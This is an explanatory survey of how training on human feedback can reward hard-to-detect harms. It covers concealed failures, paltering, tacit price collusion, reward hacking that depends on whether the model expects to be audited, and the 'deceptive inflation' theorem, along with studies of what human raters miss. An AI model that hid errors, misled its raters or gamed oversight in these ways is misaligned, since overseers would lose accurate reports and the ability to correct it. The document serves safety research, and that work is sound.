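# How learned systems come to favour hard-to-detect harms such as deception and collusion under human feedback

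## How human feedback trains a model and which harms it can miss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains artificial intelligence systems on people's judgements of the systems' output. Chatbot developers use it to make a model helpful, polite and safe in cases where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. But it corrects only the faults that the people judging the model notice. A stronger claim is that RLHF leaves in place, and sometimes rewards, harms that are hard to notice, especially misleading statements that stop short of a plain lie and prices that sellers keep high without any open agreement.

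Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel room and the booking fails. The assistant can admit the failure or claim that the booking went through. The user rates the conversation immediately, days before arriving at the hotel and finding no reservation. Admitting the failure disappoints the user and may well get a thumbs down, while the false claim gets a thumbs up that hardly anyone goes back to change. If the developer trains on those ratings, the assistant becomes more likely to make the false claim.

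### From ratings to a trained model

The introductory textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the ideas behind the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Researchers had tried versions of it for years before 2017. That year, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled it up to large neural networks that played Atari games and moved simulated robots.

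Training repeats a loop in which the model produces outputs and a person picks the better of two. In 2017 the outputs were stretches of game play or robot movement, and today they are usually answers to a user's prompt. Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors clips one to two seconds long, and the contractors took three to five seconds on average to judge each pair.

Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, to these choices. The reward model gives every output a score, and the fitting adjusts the scores until they predict as well as possible which output people picked. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the choice to the two scores r(A) and r(B):

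P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring output has a 73% chance if it leads by one point and a 95% chance if it leads by three.

In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model by trial and error so that its outputs score higher. The reward model scores the outputs in place of a person because people are slow. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The comparisons took a person less than an hour, while the robot gained about 70 hours of simulated experience. The loop then starts again, with raters judging the improved model's outputs.

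The reward model is trained only on people's choices between the options they were shown, not on what really happened. Lambert points out that the winning answer is often not correct, just better than its rival. Raters also make mistakes, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming a 10% chance that a rater responds at random. Random mistakes make the scores less precise without changing their order. But a fault that raters cannot see biases many comparisons in the same direction, and a reward model that fits the data perfectly will learn the raters' error too.

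### What each kind of rater can see

A rater here is whoever judges a model's outputs for training, whether a paid annotator, a user, or another AI model. These three kinds of rater do not see the same things.

Paid annotators work from detailed written instructions and have time to read both answers. But the request is often someone else's, and the reply doesn't affect the annotator's own life. An annotator comparing two messages about a hotel booking can't tell which is true unless the developer's interface also shows the hotel's response.

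Users know what they wanted, and they eventually find out whether, for example, a room they were told about exists. But companies usually collect their feedback before they see such consequences. Lambert describes two common methods, which are asking users to choose between two answers during ordinary use and letting them give a single answer a thumbs up or down. Not all of this feedback is used for training, and some companies may use it only to compare models with each other.

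An AI judge can read long records, including logs that no user would open, but only if the developer supplies them. Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and AI data as the reverse. An AI judge is therefore more consistent than a crowd of annotators, but if it overlooks some kind of fault, it will tend to overlook it every time. How much human and how much AI feedback goes into the latest models is not publicly known.

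Researchers call it partial observability when a rater sees only part of what the model did or caused, and the next section treats this formally. Raters also skim the parts they can see. One of the biases Lambert lists is prefix bias, in which an answer's opening influences the rater's preference far more than it should. A warning in the final paragraph may therefore have little effect on the rating, even though it is fully visible.

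### Harms that are hard to notice

A rater can recognise an insult from the sentence that contains it, so ratings should train insults away quickly. Price collusion is harder to detect. Suppose an AI agent that sets prices for a shop raises the price of a bottle of water from $2.00 to $2.40. Nothing about $2.40 is wrong in itself. To object to it, a rater would need several weeks of the rival shop's prices, both shops' costs, and some idea of what the price would be if the two were really competing. The harm is a pattern across many outputs, including some from the other seller, so a rater who judges one output at a time will not see it.

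In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. Each seller follows the other's price increases and responds to cuts with its own, until undercutting is no longer profitable. The sellers exchange no messages, so a rater has no incriminating email to mark down.

Soft deception means creating a false belief by omission, selective truth, vagueness or bluff rather than by a plain, checkable lie. Paltering is misleading someone with statements that are literally true. Suppose a hotel has just turned a guest down. The booking assistant would be lying if it wrote that the hotel had confirmed the room. Writing instead that the hotel has the guest's name and dates would be paltering, because the statement is true but suggests that the room is booked. A rater who checks that statement against the record will find no error.

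Detectability is the probability that a rater notices a harm when judging the output that contains it. It depends on who the rater is and when they judge the output as much as on the harm. For example, the false report of a booking has low detectability for a user about to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but high detectability for an AI judge that has the booking log.

The severity of a harm, meaning how much damage it does, is separate from how easy it is to detect. A swear word is easy to spot and mostly harmless, while a summary of a pension plan that leaves out the exit fee can cost its reader thousands and still read well. Severity affects training on comparisons only through raters who notice the harm, and even then only weakly. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one contains a fault, and that a rater who notices the fault always picks the other answer. If raters notice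 it 90% of the time, the faulty answer wins 5% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula places it about 2.9 points below its rival. If they notice it 2% of the time, it wins 49%, and the gap shrinks to 0.04 points. The calculation doesn't include how bad the fault is. Annotators can often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert notes that even some projects with finely graded scales reduced the marks to a win or loss before training the reward model.

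### Four routes from feedback to hidden harm

There are at least four explanations for why a model causes a harm that raters miss, and they require different evidence. The raters' failure to notice the harm does not explain why the model causes it.

The booking example illustrates *rewarded concealment*, in which an output that hides a fault gets a better rating than one that shows it. This can happen even if raters often notice the fault. If a false report beats an honest one in nine comparisons out of ten when unnoticed, and always loses when noticed, it still wins more than half of all comparisons as long as raters notice fewer than about 44% of cases. An experimenter can test for rewarded concealment by writing two reports of the same failure, one that admits it and one that covers it up, and asking raters to choose. If raters prefer the cover-up, but prefer the admission once they have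 the missing record, the ratings reward concealment, and training on them should make cover-ups more common.

The standard early example comes from the 2017 project, in which developers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people judge its attempts on video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the raters approved. OpenAI presented this as a case of a policy (the trained network that chooses the actions) tricking its evaluators. It said the developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth and so made the trick easier to detect. Training had moved the hand towards positions that scored well, and this did not require the hand to have any notion of a camera or a person watching. The episode is weak evidence because OpenAI gave only an animation and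 a short description, with no count of how often training ended this way, and because developers could recognise the trick once they knew to look for it.

With a *missing penalty*, something other than the ratings rewards the harm, and the ratings never penalise it because raters do not see it. Ratings are rarely the only influence on a model. Developers also build training data from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, and an agent that runs a shop might train on its profits. High prices bring profit whether or not a rater ever sees them. In such cases, raters should give the same marks to outputs with and without the harm, whereas under rewarded concealment they would favour the harmful version. The harm should also rise and fall with the other reward. The high prices should disappear if developers stop rewarding profit, but remain if they remove only the ratings.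 A habit that grew out of rewarded concealment, by contrast, would never have formed without ratings.

Raters and automated monitors catch some misbehaviour, but penalising it can cause *displacement*, in which a visible form of a behaviour gives way to a less visible one. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argued that "penalizing misbehavior rewards subtle misbehavior". A model that loses reward whenever someone catches it also learns which useful but unwanted behaviours go unnoticed. Supervisors will then struggle to tell a better-behaved model from a subtler one. This was a prediction in a position paper, and a simple example shows why it is plausible and why it need not be a disaster. Imagine a sales agent that lies outright in 50% of its conversations, palters (misleads with true statements) in 10% and is straightforward in 40%.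 If a penalty eliminates the lies and the other two habits keep their proportions, the agent now palters in 20% of conversations and is straightforward in 80%. Paltering has doubled, but deception as a whole has fallen from 60% to 20%. If paltering sells as well as lying did, however, further training will favour it over honesty and its share will grow.

To show displacement, an experimenter needs to measure the subtle behaviour in a way that the penalty itself does not use, and compare the penalised training run with a second run without the penalty. The subtle behaviour has to be more common in the penalised run. If it is equally common in both, the penalty has failed to reach it, which is another case of a missing penalty.

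None of the processes described so far requires the model to represent the possibility of being caught. Scott Emmons, a co-author of the formal work on partial observability, made the same point about deception to Daniel Filan in episode 33 of the podcast AXRP. The definition of deception in that work does not require the agent to model a person's beliefs. The agent only has to learn, through trial and error, to behave in ways that leave people with less accurate beliefs about the world and earn it more approval.

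*Detection-conditional behaviour* is the exception, in that the model itself estimates whether anyone will notice and acts accordingly. Ngo and colleagues described one version, situationally-aware reward hacking, in which a model behaves as its developers intend most of the time and exploits flaws in the feedback only where it predicts that nobody will detect it. This requires situational awareness, their term for a model's ability to apply knowledge about itself and its circumstances when choosing what to do. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model works out which lies could be exposed by the available tools for inspecting its internal workings, and tells only lies that those tools could not expose.

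To test whether a model takes the chance of detection into account, an experimenter can give it the same task with the same payoff many times, and mention in half of the runs that an auditor will read the log. A model that estimates its chances of being caught will misbehave less in the audited runs, whereas a habit that came from concealment, a missing penalty or displacement should show up equally in both halves. However, a model may simply have learned to react to the word "audit" because audits and penalties went together in training, so cues that never occurred in training make a better test.

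Without such a comparison, the pattern of a model's misdeeds reveals little about its cause. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), an account of a released model running a simulated business, offered the "speculative reading" that the model's limits followed how detectable a behaviour was, not how severe. A model that estimates its chances of being caught would behave this way, but so would a model that has never made such an estimate, if its training had removed only the harms that raters could see.

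## What theory predicts when raters see only part of what a model does

As the booking example showed, a fault that raters often miss can win more comparisons than it loses. Another illustration, again with invented numbers, shows how much this can matter once training begins. An assistant can summarise a contract in two ways. One summary includes an awkward clause. The other leaves the clause out and reads more smoothly. Raters notice the omission with probability d. Those who notice it prefer the flawed summary only 5% of the time, and those who miss it prefer the flawed summary 70% of the time. The flawed summary therefore wins this share of comparisons:

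0.05 × d + 0.70 × (1 − d) = 0.70 − 0.65 × d

If raters notice one omission in five (d = 0.2), the flawed summary wins 57% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward model score about 0.28 points higher than the other summary's. Each summary wins half the comparisons when raters notice about 31% of omissions.

Reinforcement learning can turn a lead of only 0.28 points into a large rise in flawed answers. Besides rewarding high scores, developers usually penalise a model for drifting away from its original behaviour. Training that best balances the two multiplies the original odds of the flawed answer by exp(lead / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a model that left the clause out of 10% of its summaries before training would leave it out of about 65% afterwards.

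Severity again matters only if it changes how raters behave, and it matters much more if it makes them notice more omissions than if it makes them penalise the noticed ones more heavily. Suppose the omission is so serious that raters who notice it never choose the flawed summary. At d = 0.2, the flawed summary still wins 56% of comparisons. If the severity instead makes raters read more closely, so that they notice 40% of omissions, the flawed summary wins only 44% and training starts to discourage the omission.

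### What a rater makes of a silent log

The illustration assumes that raters who miss the omission prefer the flawed summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead derived raters' preferences from what the raters believe about things they cannot see. In their model, an AI agent moves through a sequence of states, such as the conditions of a computer while the agent installs software on it. Each state has a value to the rater, and the sum of these values, called the return, is the true value of the whole sequence. The agent sees every state, but the rater sees only an observation of each one, and different states can produce the same observation.

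The rater therefore has to guess. After seeing the observations, the rater assigns a probability to each sequence of states that could have produced them and uses these probabilities to average the true returns. Between two outputs, the rater tends to prefer the one with the higher average, with the random error that the Bradley-Terry formula allows for. The training algorithm, however, treats the rater as someone who saw everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it learns the return as it looks to the rater:

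apparent return = sum over possible sequences of (rater's probability for the sequence × its true return)

Training then searches for the policy with the highest apparent return, which need not be the policy with the highest true return.

The main example is an agent that installs the driver for an Nvidia graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running other calculations on the card. The rater sees only the log. The CUDA installation may fail, and the agent can add a short command that discards error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater believes with probability q that the agent hid a failure, and with probability 1 − q that it stopped after installing the driver. In the table, r is the extra harm the rater attributes to a failure that the agent hid.

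| What happened after the driver installation | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | Nothing | 1 | 1 − q(5 + r) |
| CUDA installation succeeded | Success message | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA installation failed openly | Error message | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installation failed and the agent hid it | Nothing | −4 − r | 1 − q(5 + r) |

Hiding a failure gets a better rating than showing it when 1 − q(5 + r) > −4, or equivalently when q < 5 / (5 + r). With r = 1, the threshold is about 83%. A rater who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure will still score it slightly above an error message that confirms one (−3.8 against −4), because there is a 20% chance that nothing went wrong.

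How strongly the rater objects to concealment affects the threshold here, but only in proportion to the rater's suspicion. If the rater thinks there is a 2% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, r would have to exceed 245 for the ratings to favour the error message, which means the rater would have to mind the concealment 49 times as much as the failure itself.

Lang and colleagues also ran the example as a small simulation, with a formula in place of a human rater. As they varied q and r, the trained agent switched between hiding and showing errors at exactly the values the calculation predicted. This confirms the algebra, but it isn't evidence about how suspicious real raters are. The example does show that training can reward concealment even when the rater reasons sensibly from a log that shows no errors.

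### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To generalise from the example, Lang and colleagues measure a rater's mistakes in each direction. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short, with each set to zero otherwise. They average each error over everything a policy does and use the averages to compare the policy with a reference policy, normally the one that is truly best for the rater.

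A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and looks better to the rater. The definition follows an account of deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. In the CUDA example, suppose the installation succeeds half the time, r = 1 and the rater's suspicion q is 50%. An agent that logs its errors has an average return of 3.5, both true and apparent. An agent that hides them has a true average return of 3.0 and an apparent one of 4.5. Training selects the second agent, and the rater overestimates its return by 1.5 points on average.

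A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but achieves a lower true return. It leaves the rater better informed but gives up too much return to do so. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting going through last week's work, when 15 minutes would do, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

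Their central theorem applies when a given state always produces the same observation, the rater compares averages as described, and training finds a policy with the highest possible apparent return. If that policy is not truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the apparent return minus the true return equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that training selects lowers the true return and cannot lower the apparent return. The difference between them must therefore grow, which requires the overestimation error to rise or the underestimation error to fall. In the CUDA example, the difference grows from 0 to 1.5, entirely because the overestimation error rises. The paper extends the result to direct preference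 optimization, a popular method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The theorem is conditional and does not show that the apparent and true returns favour different policies in any real system, or how large the loss would be. It also covers a narrower range of deception than its name suggests. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater's observations depend only on the state of the environment, and leave out cases where an agent tells the rater what it has done, such as when an investment manager assures a client that a shrinking portfolio is growing. The theorem therefore applies most directly to omission, where the agent removes or withholds evidence, and less directly to paltering or lying in a written report.

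Within those limits, the pressure to hide things is quite general, and it even extends to bad luck. In another of their examples, the environment sometimes starts in a bad state through no fault of the agent. The policy with the highest apparent return gives up some real reward to take a route that hides how things began. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) uses a related definition that doesn't require the rater to overrate the agent. There, an assistant interferes with observation if its action gives the person a less informative view of the state than another available action would. Suppressing an error message fits this definition whether the person reacts to the silence with trust or alarm.

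### Why suspicion alone does not solve the problem

If trusting raters encourage hiding, one remedy is to make them more suspicious. In the CUDA example, this works as long as the installation has a good chance of success. Once q rises above the threshold, the agent that logs its errors gets the best ratings.

Making the rater suspicious of silent logs fails when the installation is unlikely to succeed. If the chance of success is below one in three, the agent should stop after the driver and collect its return of 1. Suppose the chance is 10%, r = 1 and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Stopping then has an apparent return of −4.4, because the rater mistakes it for a hidden failure. Trying to install CUDA with full logging has an average return of −2.5, both true and apparent, so training selects that policy. The agent makes an attempt that will probably fail, and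 the only benefit is that the log shows it hid nothing. The rater judges this policy accurately, but its true return is 3.5 points lower than that of stopping. At these odds, no level of suspicion leads training to the right policy, as long as success is possible at all. Hiding errors always has a higher apparent return than stopping, because both can produce a silent log but an attempt occasionally produces a visible success.

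A companion example reverses what silence in the log means. An agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if its installation fails, so a log without NumPy can mean that the agent succeeded or never tried. The agent can also request a detailed log, which the rater dislikes reading. Suppose a successful installation earns 5 points, a failed one loses 1, the detailed log loses 1, and the installation works half the time. The best policy is then to try installing NumPy with the default log, which adds 2 points on average.

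Training never selects the policy of installing NumPy without the unwanted detailed log. A rater who is 90% confident that silence means success credits an agent that skips NumPy with 4.5 points for work it hasn't done, so skipping is rated best, which is deceptive inflation. A rater who is only 10% confident gives the agent 0.5 points for the skipped work, and the best-rated policy is then to install NumPy with the detailed log. The best-rated policy switches from the detailed log to skipping when the rater's confidence rises above 30%.

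Overjustification is the milder of the two failures, and for some purposes it is not a failure at all. Filan suggested that an AI that takes pains to keep people informed might be welcome, and Emmons agreed that overjustification is less a new danger than a trade-off between two things people want. He also described it as a hopeful counterweight, because the training that gives an agent a reason to hide its failures also gives it a reason to reveal its successes. Such caution still has drawbacks, which may be large when proof is hard to produce or the rater has little time.

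### What modelling the rater can recover

Part of the problem is that the training algorithm treats every rating as if the rater had seen everything. Lang and colleagues asked how much better an algorithm could do if it were given exactly what the rater saw and believed. In a simple example Emmons gave Filan, a person's screen swaps red and blue. Ordinary RLHF will learn the wrong favourite colour, but an algorithm given information about the swap can reverse it.

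Such knowledge does not always settle what the rater values. The algorithm can learn the true return only up to a constant, which is harmless, and up to what the authors call the ambiguity. This consists of every change to the values of states that leaves the rater's average unchanged for every possible observation. If G is the true return, the ratings fit any function of the form

G + G′ + c

equally well, where c is a constant and G′ is a return function, built up from values of individual states, that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs whatever the rater sees.

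The CUDA example contains an ambiguity of this kind. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that discards errors. Suppose the rater considers both equally likely and values success at 10 either way. An algorithm could instead infer that success is worth 30 with the command and −10 without it, and an agent trained on these values would learn to suppress errors. More data would not help, because the average is still 10 and the rater would make the same comparisons under either set of values.

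In the NumPy example, the rater cannot tell a quiet success from a skipped installation, but the algorithm can resolve this ambiguity. It gets the values of individual states from other logs and works out the missing values by subtraction.

As a proof of concept, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that included the rater's beliefs, on two examples with two settings each. Ordinary RLHF found the optimal policy in none of the four settings, and the modified version found it in three. The researchers attribute one of the three to luck, because the ambiguity remained and the algorithm happened to find a good answer. The theory explains the other two, both in the NumPy example. The test was also easier than real training, because they wrote the rater's beliefs themselves and gave them to the algorithm, and the world had so few possible histories that the algorithm could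 learn from every pair.

Nobody has such a description of a real rater. A slightly wrong description does only slight harm if there is no ambiguity, and the error has a proven bound. When there is ambiguity, the modified algorithm can do even worse than ordinary RLHF, because some return functions that fit the ratings lead to worse policies than maximising appearances does.

Another obstacle is that people don't hold probabilities over complete histories of a computer system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replaced these with beliefs about features, the higher-level properties a person cares about, such as whether a program works. The rater judges an output by how strongly each feature seems to be present, while the true return depends on how strongly it is actually present. The ambiguity vanishes if the linear span of the rater's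 beliefs across all observations includes every combination of features that can occur.

This version also includes raters who see everything but lack the skill to judge it. A rater may read an entire mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct, which affects training in the same way as hiding the faulty step would. The experiments with misled evaluators mostly involve raters like these, who lack time or expertise.

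Lang and Forré also show that an algorithm does not need the rater's exact beliefs. It can use a broader model of those beliefs, provided that this model can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model, which may already contain the features people care about. They have not tested this proposal, and developers would have to trust those representations instead of an exact model of the rater's beliefs.

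### Older results on objectives that leave something out

In all these examples, concealment itself improves the rating. Older work shows that incentives covering only part of the job can cause problems even when nobody conceals anything. Of the four routes, this work concerns the missing penalty.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. It starts from the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers paid this way to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to write and speak well. A footnote adds that in 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

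In their model of a building contractor, the homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is courteous and careful, and the job is worth nothing without any courtesy or care. The best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Any bonus, however small, makes the contractor focus entirely on finishing on time, because an hour spent on anything else earns nothing extra. With a fixed sum, the contractor will still do a certain amount of work and divide it as the homeowner asks.

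The closest equivalent for an AI model would be to train it less heavily on ratings, so that it keeps more of its earlier habits. But how well this works depends on how good those habits are, and a model may have nothing like the contractor's willingness to do decent work unpaid.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that rewarding the measured task does no damage when effort on it makes the unmeasured task easier, because a bonus for the first then improves both. The same could be true of a model whose careful reasoning makes its answers clearer to raters and also more accurate in ways they cannot check. The worrying prediction therefore depends on a conflict between what looks good to raters and what is good. The contract summary has such a conflict, because leaving out the clause makes it read more smoothly.

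Lang and colleagues point to a more recent precursor, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), in which Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed an AI system whose objective omits some of the things a person values. Everything the person values competes for limited resources, so the system can increase what its objective includes by taking resources from what it omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified the conditions under which optimising any such objective indefinitely makes the person arbitrarily badly off. They also found that the person can do better by updating the objective while the system is optimising it. In RLHF, new ratings of the improved model could serve as these updates, but only if the raters can by then see what they missed earlier.

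Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the economic model to AI training. An AI model divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The AI model weights each aspect by λ times the evaluation's weight plus 1 − λ times the developer's true weight, so an aspect outside the evaluation gets only the second term. They prove that the AI model will put no more effort into such aspects than the developer would want, and usually less.

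The size of the effect depends on λ, which measures how strongly the evaluation influences the model's behaviour. Suppose two aspects of the work matter equally, the evaluation covers only one of them and gives it its proper weight, and quality rises with the square root of effort. With λ = 0.8, the unevaluated aspect receives about 4% of the effort instead of half. With λ = 0.2, it receives about 39%. A model that has largely absorbed what its developers want (low λ) is therefore fairly safe even when evaluation is patchy, but the theory includes no method for making λ small.

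Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as developers give models more tools. Each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check. Five tools make 10 pairs and 50 tools make 1,225, so unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of quality that evaluation covers will shrink towards zero. To the objection that one judge could assess the whole job, they reply that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback. This is the weakest step in the argument, because their own formula counts an aspect as covered if it affects the score, and a single score can drop in response to hundreds of different faults. Coverage therefore depends on how many of those faults the judge notices. The paper contains no experiments, but Wang and Huang suggest a good one, which is to give the same model more and more tools and measure the aspects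 that nobody scores.

### How far the theory applies to real training

A rater who knew the agent's policy would be much harder to mislead. Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about the environment, the policy's apparent return equals its true return. For example, a rater who knew that the agent always suppresses CUDA errors would treat a silent log as a certain failure. When r = 1, the rater would score that log at −5, below the −4 for an open failure, so the agent would no longer gain by hiding errors.

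"When Your AIs Deceive You" calls this assumption unrealistic, particularly in RLHF, where the ratings change the policy and a rater would have to keep up with an agent that their own judgements are altering. Filan suggested to Emmons that a rater who expects deception will get an agent that over-explains itself, while one who hardly expects it will get an agent that deceives, so both will be wrong. Emmons replied that his team had considered choosing the rater's beliefs strategically, for the results they would produce rather than for their accuracy. For instance, a developer might instruct raters to treat every missing report as a failure. That would discourage suppression, but it would also lead to unnecessary attempts like the ones in the CUDA example.

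Some cases can't be fixed by instructing raters differently. Lang and colleagues construct one with three possible outcomes, which can be pictured as a repair job. The agent can do a thorough repair, apply a cosmetic patch or cause a visible breakdown. The thorough repair is best, but it looks just like the patch when it works and has a small chance of ending in a breakdown. If raters score the normal appearance above a breakdown, the agent does best by applying the patch, because it never breaks down visibly. If they score a breakdown higher, the agent does best by causing one. No way of rating favours the thorough repair, so the only remedy is to let raters see more. Emmons suggested to Filan that developers could build tools for inspecting what an agent did on a computer or the internet, and weigh the cost of the tools and the raters' time against the improvement in feedback.

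Real raters also differ from the one in the model, who averages over every possibility. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption generous and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. That is plausible for raters who skim, but less obvious for raters who follow rules. A rater told to reject any report without evidence may do better than one who weighs probabilities.

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that training finds the best-rated policy. Actual training stops early, works from limited data and penalises large departures from the original model. Emmons told Filan that the team had not analysed how training would arrive at the best-rated policy. However, a lemma in the paper's appendix applies to any two policies, optimal or not. If one looks better to the rater but is actually worse, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the other.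 The result therefore also applies to an ordinary training run whenever ratings have gone up while real performance has gone down.

The lemma does not establish how often training reaches such a point. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model does, so an agent that never suppresses an error message during training will never receive the higher rating for doing so.

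## Experiments with human evaluators

In theory, what training does to a model depends on what its raters overlook. Experiments with real people have found that what they overlook varies widely with the task, the tone of the text and the time available. It is much harder to show that training on raters' judgements makes a model better at getting errors past them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect for two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, but a later reanalysis found serious faults in how they had trained the models for one of the tasks.

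### What people miss when they rate outputs

A confident tone makes errors harder for raters to spot. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used instructions hidden from the raters to make five language models answer the same kinds of request in different styles. Crowdworkers then marked the answers for errors and were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

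| Style of answer | Crowdworkers flagged a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every flag was correct, the crowdworkers caught only about 21% of the factual errors in ordinary answers and 9% of those in authoritative ones, compared with 57% in cautious ones. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, but bias would not easily explain such a wide gap.

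Other crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality and tended to give more assertive answers higher scores (a correlation of 0.68). In a companion experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score far more than a factual error did. With raters like these, a model that doesn't know an answer would score higher by guessing confidently than by admitting that it doesn't know.

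People do better on narrower tasks. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people to use the internet to judge the factual accuracy of single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, 1,918 sentences in all. Individual judgements were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%. In a later round, after the same pool of raters had gained more practice, individual accuracy reached 82.7%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine scored 87.7%. Errors included both accepting false sentences and rejecting true ones, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much false material people accepted.

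The same team gave people the AI fact-checker's help on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. Seeing its search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, the gain was no longer statistically significant, because they followed the verdict whether it was right or wrong. The best arrangement used the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and a majority vote of people who saw only the evidence for the rest, and it got 91.3% right. But once practice had made the raters more skilled, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

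Long technical work is harder to evaluate than single sentences. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them, an average of more than four per paper, and considered 86 of them more substantive. The checker found only 60% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted as a test, so the papers probably contained more. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), researchers re-examined 100 human annotations of papers from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and found that 26% were wrong even though all had passed a quality check. They reported that annotators often overlooked fine details. Neither study involved people rating a model's answers for training, but anyone who rates an AI-written research report has a similar task.

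People who cannot check a claim may rely on signs that it has been checked. Search Arena is a website where users put a question to two AI systems with web search and vote for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes and found that users preferred answers with more citations. In a sample of roughly 800 conversations, this preference was almost as strong for irrelevant citations as for those that supported the claim. Their weights in the Bradley-Terry formula were 0.273 and 0.285 respectively, so a one-unit lead in either type on the study's scale corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. The analysis is correlational, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have won for other reasons.

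Specialists were harder to impress with irrelevant citations. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, they clearly preferred citations that supported the text. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied 12,249 of these comparisons and found that a wider spread of sources slightly helped an answer, while a larger number of citations slightly hurt it. In a second, much smaller dataset, annotators with doctoral-level training marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. Both groups of experts had access to the cited sources. An irrelevant citation can therefore be hard for a casual user to detect but easy for a specialist who opens the link. Workload also matters. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and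 the number of citations, and reported that the checking overwhelmed them.

### Judging a model before and after training

None of this shows that training on people's judgements teaches a model to exploit their weaknesses. Hosking and colleagues found a hint that it might: Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, so a proper test has to compare the same model before and after RLHF.

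Earlier researchers had often caught models exploiting the automatic score used in training in ways that any reader would notice, such as barely readable summaries that scored well on a standard measure. Wen and colleagues tested whether a model would also learn to fool people who had taken no part in its training. They distinguished three kinds of reward: the oracle reward is whether an output is really correct, the human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time, and the training reward is the automatic score used in place of human judgement during reinforcement learning.

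The question-answering task used QuALITY, a collection of long passages with multiple-choice questions. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, which used problems from APPS, the model wrote a program that counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average. The starting models were small versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, with seven billion parameters each.

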